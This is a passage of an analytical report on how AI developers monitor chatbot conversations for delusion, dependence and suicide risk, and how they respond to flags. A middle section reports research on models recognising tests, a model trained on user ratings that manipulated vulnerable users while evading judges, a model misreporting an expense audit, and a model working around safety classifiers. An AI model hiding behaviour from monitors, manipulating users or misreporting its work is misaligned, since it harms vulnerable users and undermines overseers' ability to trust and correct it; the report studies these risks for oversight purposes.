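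The published rates of worrying signs come from conversations that developers can read. Sharma and colleagues studied only consumer conversations on Claude.ai, and OpenAI's weekly estimates cover ChatGPT users. Neither figure includes users of other companies' apps. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't give the share of their traffic that is under zero retention or the share that comes from companion apps.

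Most zero-retention traffic probably carries little risk of this kind. It comes from businesses that have applied for special terms, and much of it is presumably code, contracts and customer service. Conversations about software were among the least worrying in the Claude study.

Companion apps could matter far more than their size suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that one has 5 million weekly users, less than a hundredth of ChatGPT's total, and that 5% of them are unhealthily attached. That would be 250,000 people, about a fifth of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who OpenAI estimates show heightened attachment. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in most of the companion chats they analysed, but users had chosen to donate those chats, so the true rate could be far above or below 5%.

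The cases in the press do not settle the matter either. Most of the Stanford logs came from ChatGPT, which has far more users than any companion app and lets them export their conversations with dates. Someone harmed while using a model run on a home computer might have kept no log, and their family might not know which model it was.

Companion companies can usually read their own users' chats, so they could supply the missing numbers by running the published classifiers on a random sample and reporting the results by hours of use. For models on private computers, researchers would have to ask people directly. A long-term survey like the one Suh and colleagues conducted could perhaps include a question about where people run their chatbots.

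## Whether a model that knows it is watched could avoid detection

ChatGPT flattered Allan Brooks so openly that classifiers flagged most of the replies Adler tested, and the other logs from 2025 contain similar flattery. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the models toned it down to get past a monitor. These cases therefore don't establish whether a monitor would detect a model that behaved differently because its developer might be reading.

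ChatGPT's false claim that it had escalated Brooks's complaint was the nearest thing to concealment in his chats. The claim was in the log, so it hid nothing from OpenAI. A model trained to satisfy users could easily have made it without trying to deceive the company.

To avoid detection deliberately, a model would have to recognise that someone might be observing it and have a reason to hide what it was doing. It would also have to influence the user through messages that each look harmless. A model might meet one of these conditions without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

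### Recognising a test

Nearly all the evidence on whether models recognise that they are being watched is about tests. The best-known figure is for OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported results from alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. During one stretch of o3's training, the share of these tests in which its reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

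That stretch of training rewarded the model for solving tasks and came before any safety training. According to OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), it included no alignment tests, so the model had not simply practised on them. The rate stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill. The scenarios OpenAI describes involve things like falsified logs and impossible coding tasks, not lonely or deluded users.

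Figures for later models depend heavily on what the testers measured. Forkast, a news site, reports Apollo's counts for two OpenAI models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic document, covers Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reproduces results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models.

| Model | What the testers measured | Result |
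|---|---|---|
| A saved version of GPT-5.5 | Samples in which the model stated that it was in an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Test transcripts with internal signs that the model suspected a test | About 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Test runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test unasked | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Correct answers when asked to tell real usage data from a synthetic copy | 95% |

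Opus 5 could distinguish real data from a copy when asked, but rarely raised the subject unprompted. The Institute attributes the low rate mainly to new methods that make its tests more realistic, but warns that a model may act on a suspicion it never states.

Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test in 6.8% of its turns, but the model showed these signs and also stated its suspicion in only 0.3% of turns. Reading its words alone would have missed about 95% of the turns with internal signs, though those signs are uncertain too, since another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Because a model can suspect a test without saying so, the drop from 43% to 16% between the two OpenAI models could mean that the newer one suspects tests less often, or only that it says so less often. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests "significant, and not always verbalized".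 It found stated awareness significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The researchers treat these results as an upper limit on what models notice unasked, provided that the models answer honestly. The models responded partly to writing style, since all of them tended to judge transcripts written by Claude as more like real use.

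### Recognising a monitor

Live monitoring gives a model far fewer signs that it is being watched than a test does. A test uses an invented situation, which can look contrived, whereas a monitored chat comes from a real user and its text is the same whether or not a classifier reads it afterwards. The exception is a live check that adds instructions to the system prompt, because those instructions are part of the model's input.

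*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided against misbehaving, but did not seem to realise that anyone would read its reasoning.

OpenAI has looked for signs of this awareness in real traffic. It uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the task. Its software flagged about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies in a sample as metagaming, and human reviewers confirmed them. None of the confirmed examples showed awareness that the model was in live use. The search could find only awareness that a model had put into words.

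A model could learn that any chat may be read without detecting a monitor, because companies describe their monitoring in public and those descriptions may be in its training text. If it behaved well whenever it might be watched, it would then behave well everywhere, and monitoring would prevent misbehavior without catching any. OpenAI worries that a model might conclude it is not being watched in some settings. For example, it might decide that a customer with strict rules on data retention probably keeps no logs, and misbehave when that customer uses it.

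A model's ability to recognise tests mainly makes the test results less reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real chats for tests, and that one conversation in 1,000 is a test. For every test it recognised, it would mistake about 250 real chats for tests. If it behaved well only when it classified a chat as a test, it could still misbehave in the other 80% of real chats, which are in the developer's logs. A developer whose model does well in tests but looks worrying in the logs should therefore trust the logs over the tests.

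### A reason to hide

Some models behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI found that o3's reasoning about tests affected how often it misbehaved. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar finding from Anthropic. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that model's internal signs of awareness of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse.

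One explanation is that the model behaves better when it expects someone to grade it. Anthropic suggests that considering whether a request is a test may instead be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions.

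Training can make the reason for good behaviour harder to find. In one o3 scenario, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Misbehaviour in this scenario fell from 95.2% of samples late in task training to 0.7% at release, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or not to write down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI says it is still working on distinguishing between these explanations.

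These results concern tests and tasks, and they don't show that any model has a reason to hide a relationship with a user. Anthropic did find something distantly related in a task where an early version of Opus 5 could leave notes for its later sessions. While the model wrote them, a tool that translates its internal activity into words produced the phrase "self-preservation". The tool's output described the notes in the third person and did not express a wish to survive, so Anthropic does not consider it concerning in itself. But some users ask a chatbot to write memory files that carry a romantic partner's persona from one chat to the next, and the same tool would be worth running on those conversations.

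Evidence from actual use is mildly reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that monitoring of their use inside the company found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. The model did work around safety classifiers and other controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, always to finish the user's task. However, few of Anthropic's staff presumably treat the model as a lover or a prophet, and monitoring cannot detect successful evasion.

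### Influence through harmless-looking messages

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model can build a harmful relationship with a user over weeks while hiding it from a monitor. The closest work is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users.

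In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or theft. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but a few vulnerable users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give everyone else sensible advice. When the researchers tested it with two almost identical users, one described as gullible and the other as independent, it encouraged only the gullible one.

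This model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, because the tests didn't include the kind of user it had learned to target. A developer's logs include such users, so a monitor that reads real chats has an advantage over a test. The developer would still have to look at individual conversations rather than averages.

Monitors are less reliable when the influence is subtle. AI judges could usually identify harmful replies in the setting about temptations, where the chatbot openly encouraged them. They sometimes failed in other settings, including one where the chatbot learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful examples out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead began to discourage users from booking.

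Training strengthened whatever passed the filter and earned good ratings, so the chatbot didn't have to recognise the filter or plan to evade it. The same could happen if a developer trains a chatbot against its own dependence classifier while still rewarding the chatbot when users return. This is a more immediate worry than a scheming model, because it requires only an imperfect classifier and ordinary commercial incentives.

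Williams and colleagues used conversations of one or two turns. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. A real relationship can last for thousands of messages, so a model has more time to influence someone and a monitor has more text to check. Real users might also be easier or harder to influence than simulated ones.

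### The reasoning and the reply

A developer can monitor a model's written reasoning as well as its replies to the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor. This finding is based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1's control over its own reasoning, among other results, is "weak evidence" that it too may be harder to monitor.

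A chatbot influences its user through its replies, which remain in the log even if its reasoning reveals little. A monitor that scores replies for flattery or claims of sentience would still work. But the developer would lose evidence about why the model wrote those replies, and it needs that evidence to distinguish a model that is trying to please from one that is pursuing some other goal.

In an example from the Opus 5 document, the model was checking expenses and noticed that two rules charged for the same receipt. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and mention the overlap. The tool that translates internal activity found references to a grader who "likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and left out the warning. Someone reading only the reasoning would have expected an honest report, but checking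 the report against the receipts could have revealed the error without any access to the reasoning.

### When the monitor shares the model's faults

Developers often monitor a model with one from the same family. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the Claude conversations in the study by Sharma and colleagues, and GPT-5.1 scored GPT-5.4 in DelusionEval. Such a monitor might rate its own family too leniently or miss the same things as the model it is checking.

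*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes how a model can judge an action more leniently merely because the action appears to be its own. The effect may be small in some newer models. *Section 4b*, another third-party summary of the Mythos Preview document, reports a test of whether Claude models rated transcripts higher when told Claude had written them. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured these transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

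Shared blind spots are harder to fix, because hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't remove them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

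These papers did not test monitors for harmful relationships, but the same problem could arise there. If a chatbot treats a user's theory of faster-than-light travel as plausible, a monitor built from the same model may do the same and not flag the delusion. Gemini, a different company's model, helped Brooks give up his beliefs. That fits the argument for using an outside model, but Gemini also assessed his theory without hundreds of hours of earlier conversation, and a new ChatGPT chat might have been just as sceptical.

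Adding a second monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that each monitor misses a share m of the harmful conversations and that the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is:

missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two AI judges each miss 20% of harmful cases and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same 4% of cases. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes the general point that adding AI judges need not remove the errors they share. A developer would probably gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as timestamps, a human reader or a complaint from the user's family, than from another AI judge.

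### Where each side has the advantage

To keep its influence hidden, a model would have to avoid detection with nearly every user it affected, while the developer might need only one clear case to start looking for others. If a monitor flags just 1% of affected users and its misses are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 500 affected users is 99.3% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). In practice, the misses would not be independent, because the same model writes all the messages and the same monitor reads them. The few correct flags would also be mixed with many false ones. Even so, influencing many people without detection is much harder than influencing one.

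The developer also has an advantage for as long as it keeps the logs. The chatbot can't revise its old messages, so the developer can search them again with classifiers that didn't exist when they were written.

A model that knows it is watched could avoid detection more easily by influencing users slowly. In the earlier example, none of the 60 chats reached the threshold for a flag, even though the chatbot wasn't hiding anything. Ordinary, gradual dependence is probably more likely to escape notice than a deliberate campaign to recruit followers, unless developers monitor whole accounts for dependence.

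A relationship can also continue where the developer can't see it. People devoted to "parasitic AI" personas already exchange material outside their chats, and some services keep no readable logs. But if the chatbot suggested moving elsewhere, its developer's log would contain that message, which would be a more specific warning sign than affection or praise.

Users and their families can notice things that a classifier misses, such as a lost job or a brother who no longer answers the phone. The New York Times reporters found their cases without OpenAI's logs. But reports from users and families usually come after the harm has begun.

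## What developers do after a flag

After a monitor flags a conversation, a developer can respond with anything from a gentler reply to a call to the police. OpenAI has described its responses in some detail since autumn 2025. It reserves the strongest for suicide and violence, while users with delusions or an unhealthy attachment mostly just get different replies from ChatGPT.

| OpenAI's response | What prompts it | Does a person check first? |
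|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | Signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance | No |
| Move to another model | A sensitive conversation with a less safe model | No |
| Break reminder | A long session | No |
| Crisis line | Talk of suicide or self-harm | No |
| Ended chat | Fixation on violence | No |
| Alert to a parent | A teenager in acute distress | Yes |
| Alert to a trusted contact | An adult at serious risk of self-harm | Yes |
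| Account ban | A serious breach of the rules, such as planning violence | Yes |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk to other people | Yes |

Other companies have similar tools, such as Anthropic's live classifiers for Claude.

### Changing what the chatbot writes

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors helped OpenAI with the ChatGPT update it announced in October 2025. Some wrote ideal answers and others rated the model's replies. In one of the company's examples, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new model answers that no aircraft or outside force can do that, but it doesn't argue about what the user saw in the sky. It then suggests ways to calm down and asks whether the user could talk to a friend or a doctor.

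In another, less convincing example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model praises real people at some length, then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. Platformer's columnist pointed out that he wouldn't try to reduce someone's dependence on him by asking what they liked about him.

OpenAI measured the update in three ways:

| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
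|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% (n=677) | 52% (n=630) | 42% (n=507) |
| Automated score, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Fall in failing replies implied by those scores | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in failing replies in real traffic since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The automated tests showed a much larger improvement than the clinicians' assessments did, especially for psychosis and emotional reliance. Part of the gap may be because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the baseline for the automated tests was the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also used the same written definitions to train and score the model, so a model could learn to satisfy them without writing replies that a psychiatrist would consider much better.

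Disagreement among the clinicians would also make the improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose each clinician labels a reply correctly 85% of the time, which is about what their level of agreement implies. If the true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 10%, a drop of 75%, the clinicians would mark 43% of replies as bad before the update (0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 60%) and 22% after it, a drop of 49%. The real improvement may therefore be larger than the clinicians' figures. But by those figures, the new model still gave about half to three-fifths as many bad replies as GPT-4o in difficult conversations.

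These figures describe replies, so they can't show whether any user recovered, slept better or called a friend. A Stanford experiment that Platformer describes comes closer to measuring an effect on people. More than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and invented situations with chatbots, some of which the researchers had made less agreeable. People who received flattering replies felt more justified in what they had done, such as going to an ex's art show without telling their partner. They were also less willing to make up after an argument.

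This suggests that a less flattering chatbot can change what people think, at least about everyday quarrels. Someone three weeks into a delusion might instead conclude that the company had silenced the real chatbot.

That reaction is a particular risk when OpenAI moves a sensitive conversation to a safer model. The move should improve the next reply, since GPT-5.4 endorsed far fewer delusions than GPT-4o in the DelusionEval replays. But a user who has spent months with a chatbot they see as a lover or prophet would suddenly get an answer that sounds like someone else. Users who already check whether the same being has come back might take the change as proof that someone is suppressing it.

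A developer can also limit what the chatbot carries over from earlier conversations. Models in the DelusionEval tests behaved worse as conversations got longer, so starting a fresh chat would probably help, and resetting a persona might too. Users who keep "memory files" for a chatbot partner could undo the reset by pasting them into the new chat.

Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI announced an end to open-ended role-play for all users under 18. Enforcing this rule requires a way to tell who is under 18, but no classifier for delusion or dependence. The rule also takes role-play away from teenagers who were using it harmlessly.

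### Breaks, crisis lines and ended chats

By October 2025 ChatGPT was showing the kind of break reminder that OpenAI's researchers had proposed in March. A reminder after three consecutive hours would interrupt few teenage users. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports OpenAI's figure that fewer than 2% of them spent longer than that on ChatGPT.

OpenAI's published results for the October update do not cover the reminders. The company could easily measure whether people close the chat when they see a reminder, and whether they return ten minutes later. It would be harder to find out whether they spend the time they save with other people or with another company's chatbot.

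ChatGPT has offered crisis lines for longer, but Platformer points out that users can easily ignore them. Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newsletter that the company was exploring easier ways to reach help, such as a button that calls a hotline or messages an emergency contact. Moore and colleagues doubt that a phone number is enough for people who go through repeated crises. They suggest bringing human responders into the chat, who could read what led up to the crisis and stay until it passed. This would require staff at all hours, in many languages.

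In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute published a test of how often ChatGPT refers teenagers to help. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, and gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation. The institute wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 called for a crisis response.

IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) compared ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, with ChatGPT before that month. The older version gave a hotline number for 33% of the 201 prompts, and the teen version did so for 23%. The share of replies that mentioned a specific kind of medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The teen version missed more than a quarter of the referrals it should have made.

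OpenAI disputes the findings. The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* reports that the company says under-18s saw hotline resources more often during the same period, according to its own data. Both sides could be right, because OpenAI's count can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or more of them are in trouble, even if the model has become less likely to give a hotline number in reply to a given message.

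The institute's director wants ChatGPT to make a referral in 100% of the cases that need one. A chatbot could achieve this by attaching a hotline number to all 390 prompts, including the 189 for which the psychiatrists saw no need, but teenagers would soon learn to skip it. Some good replies don't need a hotline number. In one test, the chatbot identified a stopped period, near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging as signs of physical danger, and advised the user to tell their mother and see a paediatrician. The institute praised this answer.

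On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat by itself when someone seems to be fixating on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account if this happens repeatedly. The announcement does not cover delusion or dependence.

Ending the chat could be much riskier when the user is suicidal. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, are suing OpenAI. According to Platformer, they allege that the company instructed its model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm. They treat this as evidence that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. The instruction might also have been a reasonable precaution, because someone in crisis could be worse off if the chatbot ends the chat.

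Staying in the conversation helps only if the replies remain safe. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that OpenAI admitted in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. That October, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI does not say whether it counted replies or whole conversations. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being safe, a user who received 20 replies would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one bad one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

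### Telling a parent or a friend

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If OpenAI's software detects signs of acute distress and a human reviewer agrees, the parents may get an alert by email, text message or phone notification. They can't read the conversation. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents if it closes their teenager's account over violence.

Adults can choose someone to receive a similar alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how this works:

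1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. It also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. It contains no details of the chat.

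ChatGPT's trusted contact feature answers some of the privacy objections to monitoring, because the user chooses the contact beforehand and can remove them at any time. But the user has to think of setting it up while they are well. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the feature works only on personal accounts, so it won't help an employee who confides in ChatGPT through a work account.

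A small team could not review every user who might be suicidal. Roughly 1.2 million users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If one in 100 of them had named a contact and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a week, the work of roughly 30 full-time staff. If one in ten had named a contact, OpenAI would need about 300. The company could manage with fewer if its software passed on only the most serious cases, but then more of the other cases would not lead to an alert.

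The institute also tested the alerts to parents. Its testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert during these sessions. In wider testing, the institute received four alerts, all from accounts with longer histories.

OpenAI told the institute that alerts don't work until three hours after a parent links the accounts. IPM reports that some test accounts were still within those three hours but others were not. Engadget reports that OpenAI also blamed a possible technical fault for delays. The Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were fully active.

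The longer histories of the four accounts are consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but also with a system that sends an alert only after several worrying conversations. The institute could distinguish between these explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the test. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts one evening because something frightened them would get no alerts for the rest of that evening. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* warns that the feature could give parents "false confidence".

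An alert can also cause harm if it goes to the wrong person. A teenager may be distressed because of the parent who receives it, and an adult may have chosen a partner as their contact who has since become controlling. But a false alarm usually leads to nothing worse than an awkward phone call, so OpenAI can send alerts on weaker evidence than it would need to call the police.

Trusted Contact covers only self-harm, so it would probably never have sent an alert about Allan Brooks. OpenAI could let users choose to include delusions. Someone who has already been through a delusional spiral might want a brother or a friend to be told if another seems to be starting. The contact could also provide information missing from the log, such as whether the user has stopped eating or is writing a novel. This arrangement might not work for long, since the chatbot in many of the Stanford logs helped users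 explain away their friends' objections.

### Bans and the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens when its software flags an account for possible violence. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer investigation or decide that the user broke the rules. OpenAI may then close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop that person from opening new ones, though users can appeal.

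OpenAI tells the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to other people. In 2025 it referred suicidal users to sources of help instead. Its rules for violence came under scrutiny after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

When OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, its staff considered telling the police but did not, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Canadian police said about 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

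O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. British Columbia makes a similar claim in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of negligence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the authorities.

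After the ban, Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had software for finding banned users who return, but it discovered the account only after her name became public. Banning someone without telling anyone else can therefore leave a developer worse informed, because the user may keep talking to the same chatbot under a new account with no history of flags.

According to O'Leary's letter, mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI with difficult cases, and the company no longer expects a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers them to the police. Under the new rules, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses.

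In September 2026 the minister's office confirmed that OpenAI was in direct contact with the national police force's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases. The office said it would be "premature" to call these steps sufficient, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing the company's practices.

Once an attacker is known, it is easier to write a rule that would have caught them than to estimate how many other accounts the rule would flag. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every four million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen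 Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that it gave no breakdown by place or outcome. We therefore can't tell from the total how much more willing OpenAI has become to contact the police, or how often it was right to do so.

If one in 100 people OpenAI refers to the police were going to attack someone, the police would investigate 99 people who were not for each attacker they found. Many people would accept this to prevent a school shooting, but few would accept it for a user who was merely deluded. OpenAI has also argued for restraint, saying that police visits to a user's home can be distressing, according to the website Seek Your Sounds.

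A police visit can be dangerous for someone with psychosis. The threats that Alex Taylor typed before police shot him would have been a strong reason to refer him, but officers would have needed to know that he was ill and what he believed. A referral that includes only a user's threats could make such an encounter more dangerous. Police can learn from the conversation log why the person is angry and what might calm them down.

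### Taking a companion away

Unlike a ban on one user, retiring a model takes the chatbot away from everyone at once. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 after users protested its removal, but retired it in February 2026.

The protests show that many people valued GPT-4o, but they don't show that those people were ill. Some had presumably built their work around it or liked how it wrote. Others saw it as a friend or a lover. Losing the whole character would presumably hurt more than the changes that upset Replika's users.

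The retirement probably also helped some people, because the newer OpenAI models they moved to were less likely to confirm a delusion. The later drop in Spiralist posts doesn't show how people felt, since someone who stops posting may have recovered or become too depressed to write.

OpenAI could have learned much more by withdrawing GPT-4o in stages. It could have moved a random half of the model's users to another model in February and the rest in April, then compared the two groups in March using surveys and its existing classifiers for attachment and suicidal thoughts. The comparison would probably have understated the harm, because the users still waiting would have been upset about the coming loss. But it would have given some idea of whether losing a companion causes brief distress or puts people in serious danger.

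Developers face the same uncertainty when they change how a chatbot behaves within a single relationship. A user whose chatbot has said for months that it loves them may take a sudden correction as a rejection. The chatbot could stay warm while gradually claiming less about its own feelings and encouraging the user to spend time with other people. That might soften the loss, or it might prolong the dependence. Developers could compare the two approaches among consenting users over several months. OpenAI's clinicians rated one reply at a time, so they could not show which approach leaves people better off.

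### Whether commercial incentives weaken the response

Platformer argues that OpenAI has conflicting aims because it wants to make some distressed users less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT while getting people in general to depend on it more for work, entertainment and browsing the web. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that this reinforces delusions (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, 2026).

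In the Stanford experiment that Platformer describes, volunteers gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed their behaviour, trusted the chatbots that gave them more, and said they were more likely to ask those chatbots for advice again. Claude users also rated many of the flagged conversations highly. A company that judges its chatbot by ratings and return visits can therefore reward flattery even if nobody there wants to harm anyone.

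For a general chatbot, though, the conflict is probably over the default model's flattery rather than the flagged users. Even if everyone with signs of heightened attachment left, ChatGPT would lose only about one weekly user in 670, so treating these users well puts little of its business at risk. Making the default model less flattering would put far more at risk, because it would change the product for everyone. Companion apps are in a different position because they sell attachment.

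OpenAI has accepted some limits on itself. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. It also revised its published rules for model behaviour to say that ChatGPT should support users' relationships with other people. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI endorsed Adam's Law, a California law named after Adam Raine that takes effect in July 2027. The institute links the law to crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks, and says ChatGPT for Teens failed in all three areas.

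These commitments would be more convincing if OpenAI had published how they affected usage. The best evidence that a company puts safety first would be a change it kept even though people used the product less. OpenAI's record is mixed. It released the flattering update of April 2025 partly because the update brought users back, but withdrew it within days. It eventually retired GPT-4o despite the protests, though commercial motives could also explain that decision, since keeping an old model running costs money.

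## Who can check the developer's account

Only OpenAI knows whether its safety changes made people use ChatGPT less. It also holds the logs, writes the definitions, runs the classifiers and decides which results to publish. Outsiders can check some kinds of claim much more easily than others:

| Kind of claim | Who can check it now | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| The current model replies more safely | Anyone who can send it test messages | A random sample of real conversations |
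| A certain share of users show signs of psychosis | Nobody outside the company | The classifier, its error rates and the logs |
| The company did or did not flag a particular user | That user's lawyers, through a court | A quicker way than suing |
| Staff handle flags properly | Courts and regulators | Records of cases that led to no complaint |

### The October 2025 figures

Shortly before OpenAI published its estimates of distressed users, Sam Altman said that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues." In a New York Times essay, Steven Adler challenged the company to "prove it." Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* that Adler called the estimates a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI gave no rates for earlier months. OpenAI compared the model's replies before and after its update but published no such comparison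 for users, so nobody outside the company could tell whether fewer of them were in trouble.

Georgetown Law (2025) published a longer critique by three authors, including a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. They object that OpenAI didn't describe its methods in detail or commit to regular updates, and that it warned later figures might not be comparable. They also ask how independent OpenAI's clinicians are and why the company left out problems such as substance abuse.

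Some of this criticism is a little unfair. OpenAI did explain that it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms. It also says that some of the clinicians wrote ideal replies, whereas the critics suspected that they only assessed finished models. But the critics are right about the most important number. OpenAI's list of what the clinicians did doesn't include checking how many users its classifiers flagged. The clinicians' approval therefore supports the definitions and the replies, but not the estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania.

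OpenAI is right to warn that counts of such rare conversations depend heavily on how it measures them, which is a good reason to publish the error rates. If OpenAI narrowed its definition and the estimate fell to 0.04%, outsiders couldn't tell whether the drop came from the new definition or a real improvement. A company might reasonably keep some details of its classifiers secret so that people planning violence can't word their messages to avoid them, but an error rate would be of little use to those people.

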